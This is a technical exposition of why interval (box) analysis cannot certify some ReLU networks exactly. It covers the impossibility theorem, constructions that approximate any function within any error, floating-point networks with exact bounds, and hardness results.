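The tent function for xᵢ equals 1 at xᵢ, falls linearly on both sides, and is 0 at distances of δ or more from xᵢ. The network multiplies each tent by its point's label and adds the results, which takes one hidden layer.

The sum is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance, the same range that the corollary considers. If x is less than δ/2 from xᵢ, the tent at xᵢ is greater than 1/2 at x. At most one other tent is nonzero there, and it is less than 1/2 because its centre is more than δ/2 away. The tent at xᵢ therefore determines the sign of the sum.

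For the points −2, 0 and 2, the construction gives 1 − |x| on [−2, 2], the same function as the two-ReLU network. But it uses nine ReLUs, six of which can be positive near 0, and their rising and falling parts largely cancel. Box analysis cannot account for this cancellation, so its lower bound on [−ε, ε] is 1 − 4ε for ε below 1. The certified radius at 0 is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the two-ReLU network, even though both networks have the same true radius.

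In the abstract of the published version, Mirman and colleagues call it a paradox that every dataset has a robust classifier, but some simple datasets have none that interval analysis can prove robust. The theorem says that interval analysis cannot prove any single network robust at every radius below 1. It does not rule out a proof at radius 0.99. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already shown in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that some ReLU networks have box bounds arbitrarily close to the true ones.

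### Activations that are not monotone

Mirman and colleagues state that their theorems extend easily from ReLU to any monotone bounded activation. For the proof, it is enough that the activation is continuous and never decreases. The inputs that such a function maps to one value form an interval, so the midpoint of any two of them also maps to that value, which is all the theorem's elementary case requires. The lemma's case also holds, because a continuous function takes every value between its values at l and u, so suitable inputs exist strictly between l and u. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs) all meet these conditions.

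The absolute value is not monotone, since it sends −1 and 1 to 1 but their midpoint to 0. If a network applies it as one operation with its own exact interval rule, every interval strictly inside [−1, 1] gets an upper bound below 1, so the theorem is false for that operation. The corollary also fails. The function 1 − |x| then needs only one hidden neuron, and its computed interval on [−ε, ε] is exactly [1 − ε, 1]. This network has box proofs at every radius below 1 around all three points. The theorem in this form also doesn't cover networks with GELU, a common activation in language models, because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises and so is not monotone.

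An exact rule for one activation does not make the analysis of a whole network precise, because the network can still copy values and recombine them. Preliminary experiments with non-monotone activations showed no benefit, so Mirman and colleagues suspect that a more general theorem exists. They expect it to connect the difficulty of constructing a provable network with how well the analysis can represent relations between values.

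*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that depart further from the standard design. Each neuron has a point w and a bias b, and outputs b plus the largest absolute difference between a coordinate of its input and the matching coordinate of w. With one input, this is |x − w| + b. No output of the network can change by more than the largest change in an input coordinate. So if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε, no perturbation of size ε can change the prediction. Checking this margin takes one ordinary run of the network and no boxes.

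A two-layer network of this kind can solve the three-point problem completely. It scores class +1 as −|x| and class −1 as −min(|x − 2|, |x + 2|), so it predicts the label of the nearest data point. At each of the three points, the correct class scores 2 higher than the other, which proves robustness at every radius below 1. Zhang and colleagues construct such a network for any finite dataset in which differently labelled points are more than 2r apart. It has one hidden neuron per data point and is provably robust at radius r at every data point.

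They contrast this with Corollary 5.12, which they say proves that interval analysis cannot reach radius r on a certain three-point dataset. This overstates the corollary. For the points −2, 0 and 2, their separation condition requires r to be below 1, and for each such r there is a ReLU network with box proofs at all three points. The actual difference is that one distance network reaches every radius below 1, while box analysis of any single ReLU network fails at some of them.

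Their experiments also show that a provable network can be hard to find even when one exists. They trained distance networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the earlier training method, only 1.62% of the training images reached the method's target lead. With a new training objective, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and provably robust at ε = 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%.

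### Exact arithmetic

The theorem is about networks that compute with real numbers. Its proof uses exact midpoints and sums, and the corollary also uses continuity to find the points where the output is 0. Computers work with finitely many floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so a network's output can jump from positive to negative between two neighbouring inputs without being 0.

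The impossibility disappears in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any real-valued function on [−1, 1]ᵈ, some floating-point network computes the rounded function and has exact interval bounds on every box, meaning that the bounds equal the smallest and largest rounded values in the box. The intervals enclose the results of the rounded operations, so the bounds are sound for the network as the computer runs it.

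The result covers ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and most other common activations, and the function need not be continuous. It also covers the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Over the real numbers, a network with this activation can compute only affine functions, but in floating point, rounding errors make other functions possible.

Hwang and colleagues also proved a counterpart for classifiers. If a floating-point classifier is robust at a given radius on a set of inputs, then some floating-point network makes the same predictions on those inputs and can be proved robust at that radius using interval analysis.

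They explain the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic by counting. Over the reals, an exact network has to match uncountably many inputs and boxes, and the theorem of Mirman and colleagues shows that this can be impossible even for simple piecewise linear functions. In floating point, the numbers of inputs and boxes are finite, though even a network with one input has about two billion values to match between −1 and 1 in the standard 32-bit format. The construction shows that exact bounds are possible on a computer, but gives no reason to expect them in ordinarily trained networks.

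## Which non-injective functions are affected

Many non-injective functions have precise encodings, and some injective ones have none. In the abstract of the 2022 version, however, Mirman and colleagues state that no non-invertible function can be built so that interval analysis is precise everywhere, which is false if read literally. They also write that non-injective networks "necessarily induce approximation imprecision". The title of their theorem, "Non-Invertibility Induces Interval Imprecision", likewise suggests that box analysis is imprecise for every non-injective network.

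### Non-injective functions with exact bounds

Not every non-injective function has imprecise bounds. A constant, a single ReLU and the sum x₁ + x₂ are non-injective elementary operations, yet their computed bounds are exact on every box.

The theorem applies to these functions too, but because the analysis is exact, the function takes the theorem's value y in f#(M) at some point of M, so y is not spurious.

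The theorem shows a loss of precision only if f does not take the value y on M. M is a box inside the hull, but the proof does not specify which one, so the safe requirement is that f does not take the value y anywhere in the hull.

### The interior condition

Let f be a function with one output that some ReLU network computes, and let N be a non-empty compact set of inputs that f sends to y. The interior condition holds if

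f(x) ≠ y for every x in the relative interior of N's box hull.

If some N and y satisfy this condition, y is spurious on the theorem's box M. The condition depends only on the function, so this happens for every encoding, and no encoding is precise. Mirman and colleagues do not state the condition in this form; it is an interpretation of their theorem that identifies cases where the theorem guarantees a spurious output.

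Geometrically, the condition means that f equals y only on the boundary of the box hull, at points that together touch every face. The inside of the box is connected and f is continuous, so f is either above y throughout the inside or below y throughout. Therefore y is the minimum or maximum of f on the whole hull.

The absolute value meets the condition with N = {−1, 1} and y = 1, and 1 − |x| meets it with the same N and y = 0.

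The restriction to one output is necessary. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1/2)).

This function maps both (0, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 0), and it takes that value nowhere inside their hull, [0, 1] × [−1, 0]. But box analysis gives the exact range of both outputs on every box, because each output uses each input only once. The pair (0, 0) can still be spurious, since each entry may be possible separately when the pair is not, but this is a shape gap and the analysis is still precise.

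### The maximum of two inputs

The function max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1). The smallest box containing both points is the unit square. Inside the square both coordinates are below 1, so the maximum is too. The interior condition holds, so no ReLU network that computes max is precise under box analysis. For the usual encoding, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the analysis fails, for example, on the box [1/4, 3/4]², where it computes an upper bound of 5/4.

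The same argument applies near every point (c, c) on the diagonal. For any s > 0, the points (c, c − s) and (c − s, c) both have maximum c, and every point inside their hull has a smaller maximum.

Baader and colleagues reach this conclusion differently, by proving that no ReLU network for max is precise even under the triangle relaxation, a tighter analysis than boxes, so none is precise under box analysis either. They find this surprising because max never decreases when an input grows. The exact range of such a function on a box can be found by evaluating it at just two corners, the one with the smallest coordinates and the one with the largest.

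Those two evaluations also give an exact interval rule for max when it is treated as a single operation. The output's lower bound is the larger of the two lower bounds, and its upper bound is the larger of the two upper bounds. A verifier that uses this rule for a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each group of neurons, loses no precision within any one group. As with the absolute value, the impossibility result applies to networks that build max out of ReLUs.

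### One input: only monotone functions have precise encodings

The interior condition lets us determine exactly which functions of one input are affected. If a continuous function f is not monotone, it has a peak or a dip, meaning there are three points p < q < r such that f(q) is larger than both f(p) and f(r), or smaller than both.

For a peak, there is a value y below f(q) but above f(p) and f(r). The function takes the value y at least once between p and q, and at least once between q and r. Let a be the last such point before q, and let b be the first one after q. Then f(a) = f(b) = y, and f is above y everywhere between a and b. So N = {a, b} satisfies the interior condition, and every encoding has a lower bound that is too low on some interval between a and b. For a dip, the same argument gives an upper bound that is too high.

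A network with one input and one output can therefore be precise only if it computes a monotone function. The earlier argument with rising and falling terms showed this for networks with one hidden layer, and the theorem extends it to any depth.

Conversely, Baader and colleagues prove that every monotone continuous piecewise linear function on an interval has a precise encoding (Theorem 9). Many of these functions are not injective, since a monotone function can be constant on a subinterval.

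### How two nested ReLUs make a step exact

The building block of the converse is a step that is 0 up to x₀, rises linearly to a height β at x₁, and stays at β from there on. Lemma 7 of Baader and colleagues encodes it as

φ(x) = β − ReLU(β − (β/(x₁ − x₀)) · ReLU(x − x₀)).

The inner ReLU cuts off everything below the bottom of the step, and the outer one cuts off everything above the top. Take x₀ = 0, x₁ = 1 and β = 1, so that φ(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). On the interval [−1, 3], box analysis goes through four steps:

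1. The inner ReLU gives [0, 3].
2. Subtracting from 1 gives [−2, 1].
3. The outer ReLU gives [0, 1].
4. Subtracting from 1 again gives [0, 1], the true range.

The formula uses x only once, so the single-use rule explains why the result is exact on every interval. (The printed proof that the step is precise drops minus signs in several lines, but its conclusion is correct.)

The same step also has an encoding with one hidden layer, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Here x appears in two terms that move in opposite directions, and box analysis on [−1, 3] gives [0, 3] − [0, 2] = [−2, 3]. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* contains a similar pair of networks for a step that falls from 1 to 0. On [0, 1], box analysis gives [0, 3/2] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

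On an interval that extends beyond both corners of the step, no network with a single hidden layer is precise. Box analysis of such a network is exact for a rising function only if no term falls. Terms that never fall can add up to a constant only if each is constant, so every term would have to be constant on the two flat stretches. But a term c · ReLU(wx + b) has at most one corner, so if it slopes anywhere, it keeps that slope to one end of the interval. A term that is constant on both flat stretches is therefore constant throughout, and a sum of such terms cannot rise from 0 to β.

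To encode any rising piecewise linear function, Baader and colleagues add up one step for each linear piece. If the function changes slope at x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ on the interval [x₀, xₙ], then

f(x) = f(x₀) + φ₀(x) + φ₁(x) + … + φₙ₋₁(x),

where φᵢ rises between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ by the amount f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ). This network copies x once for each step. The copies do no harm, because every step is lowest at the left end of an input interval and highest at the right end, so the bounds of the steps add up to true values of f. For a falling function, the construction encodes −f and changes the sign.

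For example, let f rise from 0 to 2 on [0, 1], stay at 2 on [1, 2], and rise to 3 on [2, 3]. On the input interval [1/2, 5/2], the first step has the range [1, 2] and the last has the range [0, 1/2]. Adding these ranges gives [1, 5/2], whose endpoints are exactly f(1/2) and f(5/2). The bounds are therefore exact even though f maps all of [1, 2] to a single value.

This result conflicts with a sentence in the same paper. In their review of earlier work, Baader and colleagues credit Mirman and colleagues with showing that "any function with points of non-invertibility" has no precise ReLU network, giving x = 0 for |x| as an example. But ReLU is non-invertible at every negative input, and it is precise. If a "point of non-invertibility" means a point where the function switches between increasing and decreasing, as the example suggests, the sentence is correct for functions of one input. The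 paper's abstract makes only the narrower claim that some convex functions of one input have no precise encoding.

### Several inputs: a sufficient condition only

With two or more inputs, monotonicity no longer guarantees a precise encoding, since max never decreases in either input and still has none. The interior condition rules out max, but it does not rule out every function that lacks a precise encoding.

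The running example shows this. On B = [0, 2] × [0, 1], its function is

f(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 2x₂).

For a typical value y, the preimage in B is a bent line that runs diagonally down to a corner on the line x₁ = x₂ and then continues horizontally. If N contains a single point, the relative interior of its hull is that point. If N contains two or more points of the bent line, the relative interior of the hull contains another point of the bent line, which is on the horizontal part if all of N lies there and on the diagonal part otherwise. So f takes the value y in the relative interior of every such hull, and the interior condition never holds.

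Nevertheless, no encoding of f is precise. The argument uses a technique that Baader and colleagues devised for max, which is to zoom in on the line where the function changes slope. Here that is the line x₁ = x₂. Any network has only finitely many neurons, so there is a point p on the line, and a small square around it, where every ReLU is of one of two types:

- It is stable, so on this square it acts as a linear function or outputs 0.
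- It switches exactly on the line x₁ = x₂, so its output is a combination of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Near p, the network therefore computes f as a linear function plus multiples of these two ReLUs, and box analysis of the network can do no better than the best sum of this form. Every such sum can be written as

(1 − λ)x₁ + (1 + λ)x₂ − (1 − λ) ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − λ ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

for some number λ. Let the square have half-width t. For every λ, the linear part can fall at least 2t below its value at p, and box analysis allows the ReLU terms to subtract at least another 2t at the same time. The computed lower bound is then at most f(p) − 4t. The true minimum, at the lower left corner, is f(p) − 2t.

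The loss has the same cause as in the network for |x|. Although the function never decreases as either input grows, its bend along x₁ = x₂ has to come from a ReLU of the difference between the inputs, and that ReLU increases with one input and decreases with the other.

### Loss from the function and loss from the encoding

Box analysis can also be imprecise for a function that has a precise encoding. The simplest example is the identity, written as 2x − x. On [a, b], box analysis gives

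[2a, 2b] − [a, b] = [2a − b, 2b − a],

which is three times as wide as the true range. For positive inputs, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is an ordinary ReLU network that has this problem. The function is injective, and replacing the network with a single copy of x removes the excess.

Every function has networks that give imprecise bounds, because adding x − x to any network widens its output interval without changing its function. A loss of precision therefore comes from the choice of network if another network for the same function avoids it, and from the function itself if no single network avoids it on all input boxes.

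Networks without activation functions lose precision only because of how they encode a function, since a single layer can compute any affine function with exact output bounds. For networks with several such layers, Mao and colleagues determine when the box computed layer by layer is the smallest box that contains every possible output.

For continuous functions with one input and one output, an injective function never has a forced loss if it is piecewise linear, since it is strictly monotone. With more inputs and outputs, injectivity gives no such guarantee. Consider the shear

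(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂ + |x₁|).

The shear (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁, x₂ + |x₁|) is injective on the whole plane, because its first output is x₁ and subtracting |x₁| from its second output gives x₂. The second output equals 1 at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and is less than 1 strictly between them, in the relative interior of their flat hull. By the interior condition, every ReLU network for the shear therefore has imprecise bounds on its second output. This happens even though the shear is injective, because box analysis bounds each output separately and the second output alone is not injective.

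All four combinations of injectivity and precision are therefore possible:

| | Some encoding is precise | No encoding is precise |
|---|---|---|
| **Injective** | identity | shear |
| **Not injective** | constant, ReLU, sum of two inputs, step | absolute value, maximum of two inputs |

When a loss of precision is unavoidable, it is unavoidable only for box analysis. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that every continuous piecewise linear function, including the absolute value and the maximum, has an encoding that some analysis of whole layers of neurons bounds exactly.

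### Why every image classifier is non-injective

For classifiers, asking whether the network is injective is not informative, because the answer is always no. A continuous function can't be injective if it has fewer outputs than inputs. For two inputs and one output, the reason is simple. Take two points with different output values and join them by two paths that meet only at their ends. Along each path the function takes every value in between, so it takes each of those values at least twice. (If no two points have different values, the function is constant.)

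In general, a continuous network with more inputs than outputs is non-injective on every full-dimensional box of inputs, however small. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. If the network has m outputs, every such box contains the surface of a ball in m + 1 dimensions, and any continuous map from that surface to m-dimensional space sends some pair of opposite points to the same value.

A CIFAR-10 classifier maps 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each) to ten scores, so it is non-injective on the box around every image, at every ε > 0. This is true both of classifiers that box analysis bounds exactly and of those it bounds badly, so non-injectivity alone cannot explain the difference in precision.

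A classifier's task also requires it to give different images the same label. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) relates non-invertibility to excessive invariance, where a network puts images with different meanings in the same class. Excessive invariance is a fault in the function itself, so exact bounds would not remove it.

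The shape of the preimages affects precision more than their size does. In a classifier with a single linear layer, each score difference is a linear function of all 3,072 inputs. The preimage of each value is normally a flat set with 3,071 dimensions, so a huge number of images have the same score difference. Box analysis still finds the exact range of each score difference because each input is used only once. The function |x| maps at most two inputs to any value, but no ReLU network that computes it is precise.

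## How small the imprecision can be made

The theorem of Mirman and colleagues rules out box bounds that are exact on every input box. It sets no minimum for the error, and for any continuous function there are networks whose error is arbitrarily small. But these networks need more than one hidden layer, and the known general constructions are far too large to build for image-sized inputs.

### Any continuous function, within any tolerance

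Let f be a continuous function with one output, defined on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that some ReLU network n satisfies

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

on every box B in that set, where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B. This is the interval universal approximation theorem. When B is a single point, it reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, by which some network differs from f by at most δ at every input.

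The computed interval always contains the range of n, but it may miss part of the range of f, because n only approximates f. Since n stays within δ of f, and the computed bounds stay within δ of the true bounds of f, the interval extends beyond the range of n by at most 2δ at each end.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. A network that closely approximates |x| also falls and then rises, so its computed range is too wide on some interval, but by at most 2δ. No single network achieves this for every δ.

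Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if a complete verifier can prove an accurate trained network robust on many inputs, then another network exists that is just as accurate and that box analysis alone can prove robust on those inputs. If training fails to find it, they conclude that either the trained network was too small or the optimizer failed. They show how to construct such a network, but not how to train one.

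### Slices instead of cells

A common way to approximate a function is to divide the input space into cells and add up bumps of suitable heights, one over each cell. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not enough to make box bounds precise, because an input box can span many cells. For example, the constant 1 is a sum of tent functions of height 1 centred at the integers, each falling to 0 at the neighbouring integers. On the interval [0, 9], ten tents are nonzero and each takes every value from 0 to 1. Adding the exact bounds for each tent gives [0, 10], though the tents always sum to 1.

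The construction in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* avoids this by dividing the output range as well. It cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice is 0 where f lies below it, δ/2 where f lies above it, and follows f in between. The minimum of f plus the sum of all the slices equals f.

As f increases, each slice either increases or stays the same, so every slice is lowest where f is lowest and highest where f is highest. Adding the slices' bounds therefore loses no precision, just as with the steps that make up a monotone function.

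A separate network approximates each slice by a function with values between 0 and 1, multiplied by δ/2. The construction places a grid over the input space, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between points one grid step apart. It collects the grid rectangles that enclose boxes on which f is at least δ/2 above the top of the slice. For each rectangle, it builds a bump that equals 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points. It then adds the bumps and caps the sum at 1 using 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

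The collection includes large rectangles as well as single cells because an input box can span several cells. If f is high enough on the whole box, one of the rectangles contains it, and that rectangle's bump has the exact bounds [1, 1]. The other bumps can only add to this, and the cut-off brings the sum back to 1. With single cells alone, every bump could have a lower bound of 0 on such a box, and so could their sum.

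For any input box B, the network for a slice therefore has computed bounds of

- exactly 1, if f is at least δ/2 above the top of the slice everywhere on B;
- exactly 0, if f is at least δ/2 below the bottom of the slice everywhere on B;
- something between 0 and 1 in all other cases.

Only the slices near the minimum and maximum of f on B can make the bounds imprecise. Slices well below the minimum add a fixed amount, slices well above the maximum add nothing, and slices well between the two actually run from empty to full on B. Each bound is therefore off by at most two slice heights, which is δ, however many slices and bumps the network contains.

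For example, the paper cuts −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] into five slices of height 4/5, for a tolerance of 8/5. On the box [−1, 1], the function ranges over [−2, 2] and box analysis of the network gives [−2, 6/5]. This upper bound is 4/5 below the function's maximum, an error within the tolerance.

The bumps themselves contain an operation that box analysis handles badly. With m inputs, a bump is the minimum of 2m ramps, one for each side of its rectangle, and the construction computes the minimum of two numbers as

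min(x, y) = ½ (ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

If x and y both range over [0, 1], box analysis bounds their minimum by [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. Capping the ramps at 1 and making them steep keeps this error out of the result. Inside the rectangle, every ramp equals 1, so the intervals have zero width and box analysis computes the minimum exactly. If the input box lies beyond the neighbouring grid points, at least one ramp is far below zero. The computed upper bound for a minimum is at most the average of the two incoming upper bounds, and the ramps are steep enough to keep that average negative through every round of minima. A final ReLU then makes the result exactly 0.

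### Steps from other activations

Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to activations they call squashable. An activation is squashable if it, or some combination of copies of it, never decreases and levels off at one finite value on the far left and a different one on the far right. Sigmoid and tanh qualify on their own. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0. The same combination works for softplus and ELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU.

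Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number squeezes its rise into a narrow interval, so it approximates a step from 0 to 1. The difference between two shifted steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 outside a slightly larger one. To recognize an m-dimensional box, the network adds m of these interval indicators, one for each coordinate, subtracts a little less than m, and applies another step. The input to this last step is positive only if every coordinate lies in or close to its interval.

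This replaces the awkward minimum and, with ReLUs, reduces the number of neurons needed for a box's indicator from 10m − 3 in the earlier construction to 4m + 2. The rest of the proof again uses slices, but their height is δ/3 instead of δ/2 because functions such as sigmoid never reach their limits, so each step leaves a small error.

### Two steps around three points

The points −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1, show how the positive and negative results are compatible. No single ReLU network has box proofs at every radius below 1 around all three points. The network 1 − |x| has a certified radius of only 1/2 at 0, while a classifier made of two steps has a much larger one.

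Let η be a number between 0 and 1. Let S₁ be the step that rises from 0 to 1 between −1 − η and −1 + η, and let S₂ be the same step around +1. Each is a pair of nested ReLUs with exact box bounds, for example

S₁(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 1 + η)/(2η)).

The classifier is

f(x) = −1 + 2(S₁(x) − S₂(x)).

It equals 1 in the middle and −1 on both sides, and crosses zero exactly at −1 and 1, so its true robustness radius is 1 at each of the three points.

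On the box [−r, r] with r at most 1 − η, both steps are flat, so the bounds are exact. For r between 1 − η and 1, the box reaches onto both ramps. The lowest value of S₁ is then 1/2 + (1 − r)/(2η), at the left end, and the highest value of S₂ is 1/2 − (1 − r)/(2η), at the right end. Box analysis combines the two, although no input is at both ends at once, and the computed lower bound for f is

−1 + 2(1 − r)/η.

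This is positive only if r is below 1 − η/2, so the certified radius at 0 is 1 − η/2. No precision is lost at −2 or 2, because an interval of radius below 1 around either point touches only one ramp.

| η | Steepest slope of f | Certified radius at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0.999 |

With η = 1, f is the function 1 − |x| on [−2, 2], which explains the first row. The impossibility theorem predicts the box [−r, r] with r = 1 − η/2, where the computed lower bound is exactly 0. As η shrinks, this box approaches [−1, 1] and the loss of radius shrinks in proportion, but the loss is never zero.

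The error in the output does not shrink in the same way. At r = 1, the true minimum of f is 0 and the computed lower bound is −1 for every η. A smaller η only narrows the range of radii on which the error is large enough to make the proof fail.

This requires a slope of 1/η. Multiplying the output by η would make the slope 1, but the outputs at the three points would then be only η away from zero. A certified radius close to 1 therefore requires the output to change very quickly near the boundary relative to its size at the data points.

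Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a network has box proofs on all the boxes in question if it approximates, in the sense of the interval theorem, a robust classifier whose output on those boxes stays farther than δ from the decision threshold. The network also makes the same predictions as the classifier at the data points. For 1 − |x| and a fixed radius r below 1, the output stays at least 1 − r from the threshold, so suitable networks exist. If the proof has to cover every radius below 1 at once, this distance shrinks to zero and no positive δ is small enough. The three-point impossibility is therefore a mild restriction on its own, since a suitable network loses only a thousandth of the radius or less.

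### One hidden layer is not enough

Both constructions of small-error networks and the two-step classifier stack several layers of ReLUs. One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function, but Mirman and colleagues show in their 2021 preprint that depth matters for box bounds.

They consider the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −1, +1, −1, …, and networks whose output at each point equals the label. Theorem 4.6 states that, for any α between 0 and 1, no network with one hidden layer has box proofs at radius α for

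⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more of these points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 9 points for α = 0.5, and 25 points for α = 0.1.

A zigzag through nine points shows what goes wrong:

f(x) = −1 + ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 6) − … − 2 ReLU(x − 16).

Each ReLU after the first reverses the direction of the function, so the slope alternates between +1 and −1. At the ninth point, x = 18, all eight ReLUs are active. Their slopes are 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2 and −2, which add up to −1, so the true maximum on [18 − ε, 18 + ε] is −1 + ε. Box analysis adds the absolute values of the slopes, which total 15, so its upper bound is −1 + 15ε. The certified radius is 1/15, and it would be smaller with more points.

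Making some of the ReLUs active on the left instead spreads the problem over both ends but does not remove it. Suppose there are k points. The output changes by 2 over each gap of length 2, so its slope is at least 1 somewhere in one gap and at most −1 somewhere in the next. Each turn in the zigzag therefore requires slope changes whose sizes add up to at least 2. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron changes the slope only at its corner and is active everywhere on one side of that corner.

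The outermost turns may have corners too close to the first or last point to count fully. That leaves k − 4 turns, whose slope changes have a total size of at least 2(k − 4). Each neuron that produces these changes is active at either the first or the last point. So at one of those points, the slopes of the active neurons have a total size of at least k − 4.

On a box of radius α around that point, each of these neurons can push the output towards the wrong label by α times the size of its slope. In the function most of the pushes cancel. Box analysis assumes that all of them go the wrong way together, so its bound moves by at least α(k − 4). The output at the point is only 1 away from zero, so the proof fails as soon as α(k − 4) reaches 1. This count already rules out every case in Theorem 4.6. (The published proof treats neurons with positive and negative output weights separately and arrives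 at a somewhat larger number of points.)

The abstract of the preprint leaves out the condition that the outputs equal the labels, and the result is false without it. If only the sign has to be right, the outputs can grow from point to point. The network

f(x) = −3 + 6 ReLU(x − 2) − 24 ReLU(x − 4) + 72 ReLU(x − 6) − 216 ReLU(x − 8) + …,

in which each coefficient after the second is −3 times the one before, takes the values −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on at the points. The newest slopes always outweigh the accumulated old ones, and box analysis proves every label at every radius below 1/4, for any number of points. But at the 25th point the output is about −850 billion. The theorem is better understood as a limit on one-layer networks whose outputs stay in a fixed range.

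A second hidden layer removes the limit without such growth. The network has an exact step halfway between each pair of neighbouring points, and it alternately adds and subtracts these steps. With η = 1, this gives the same zigzag between the first point and the last. Once the input has passed a step, that step is exactly 0 or exactly 1, because its outer ReLU has cut off everything that the inner one accumulated. Its slope therefore no longer contributes to the bounds. The certified radius is 1/2 at every inner point and 1 at the two ends, however many points there are. Smaller values of η raise the radius at the inner points to 1 − η/2.

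### What the constructions cost

The two-step classifier needs only four ReLUs. For a general function, the number of neurons in both constructions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because they use a separate bump for each of a huge number of rectangles. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier, even a grid with three points along each axis contains 3³⁰⁷² full-dimensional rectangles, a number with 1,466 digits. Wang and colleagues reduce the size of each indicator from 30,717 neurons to 12,290 at this input size, but this makes no practical difference to such a total.

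They also proved that, under standard assumptions, even a cleverer construction cannot be efficient in general, because finding both ends of a network's output range to within δ is computationally hard for any δ below 1/2.

The proof of that result turns a logical formula into a network with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. The formula is a list of k clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and each condition states that some variable is true or that it is false. The network has one input for each variable and works in three stages:

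1. A steep step pushes each condition to a value between 0.5 and 0.6 if it holds, and to a value between −0.2 and −0.1 if it does not.
2. For each clause, the network adds the three values and applies another step. If at least one condition holds, the sum is at least 0.1 and the step gives a value between 1/(2k) and 1/k. If none holds, the step gives −1 or less.
3. The network adds the results for all clauses. The sum is at least 1/2 if every clause holds, and negative if any clause fails, since the other k − 1 clauses together contribute less than 1. A last step turns these two cases into an output above 1/2 + δ or below 1/2 − δ.

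If some assignment satisfies the formula, the network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ. Otherwise it is at most 1/2 − δ. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 do not raise the maximum, because the first step rounds them to true or false. Knowing the maximum to within δ is therefore enough to decide whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem. A similar network for checking whether a formula holds under every assignment shows that approximating the maximum to within δ is also coNP-hard.

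Suppose an efficient method could convert any network into one whose box bounds are within δ of the original network's range. A single box analysis of the new network, on the box of all inputs, would then solve the range problem, so no such method exists unless P = NP. The same obstacle rules out a general, efficient method for converting a robust network into one that box analysis can prove robust.

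This is a worst-case result about finding the network. It leaves open whether each of these functions has a reasonably small network with good bounds, and it does not apply to functions with a simple structure, such as the alternating points on a line.

### Why floating-point bounds can be exact

In the two-step classifier the loss is η/2. Over the real numbers η cannot be zero, because a ReLU network is continuous and needs some distance to rise. On a computer, if a step rises between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, no input lands on its ramp, because there are no floating-point numbers between them.

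Rounding can produce such a step without any activation function. This happens if we add 16,777,216 to a number x between 0 and 3 in the standard 32-bit floating-point format, then subtract 16,777,216. Numbers of that size are 2 apart in this format, so the sum is rounded to a multiple of 2. The result is 0 if x is at most 1, and 2 if x is greater than 1 but less than 3. Over the reals, the result would be x. Box analysis of this step is exact because x occurs only once.

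Hwang and colleagues use rounding in this way to build their floating-point networks with exact bounds. Their construction follows the same overall plan as the two for real numbers. They first build exact steps at every floating-point number, then combine the steps into exact indicators for boxes and for arbitrary sets of inputs. Finally, they cut the target function into slices, each running from one floating-point output value to the next. There are finitely many slices, and no floating-point value lies strictly between a slice's endpoints, so the error δ is zero.

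The impossibility theorem assumes exact arithmetic on the real numbers, which floating-point networks don't use. In floating point, a step needs no ramp, and finitely many steps reproduce a whole function such as |x|, which would take infinitely many steps over the reals. For the three-point problem, scaled to fit between −1 and 1, a floating-point network can switch labels between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, and box analysis can then prove the network robust at every radius up to the switch.

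The earlier proofs do not carry over to floating-point arithmetic just by rounding all the numbers. The ReLU formula for the minimum gives a wrong result when one input is 1 and the other is so small that adding it to 1 changes nothing. The steep steps of Wang and colleagues may need weights larger than the largest floating-point number. Long sums are also difficult because a total built by repeatedly adding 1 in 32-bit arithmetic stops growing at 16,777,216. Where this effect would cause errors, Hwang and colleagues add up large groups in stages, but elsewhere in the proof they rely on it to keep a very long sum from overflowing.

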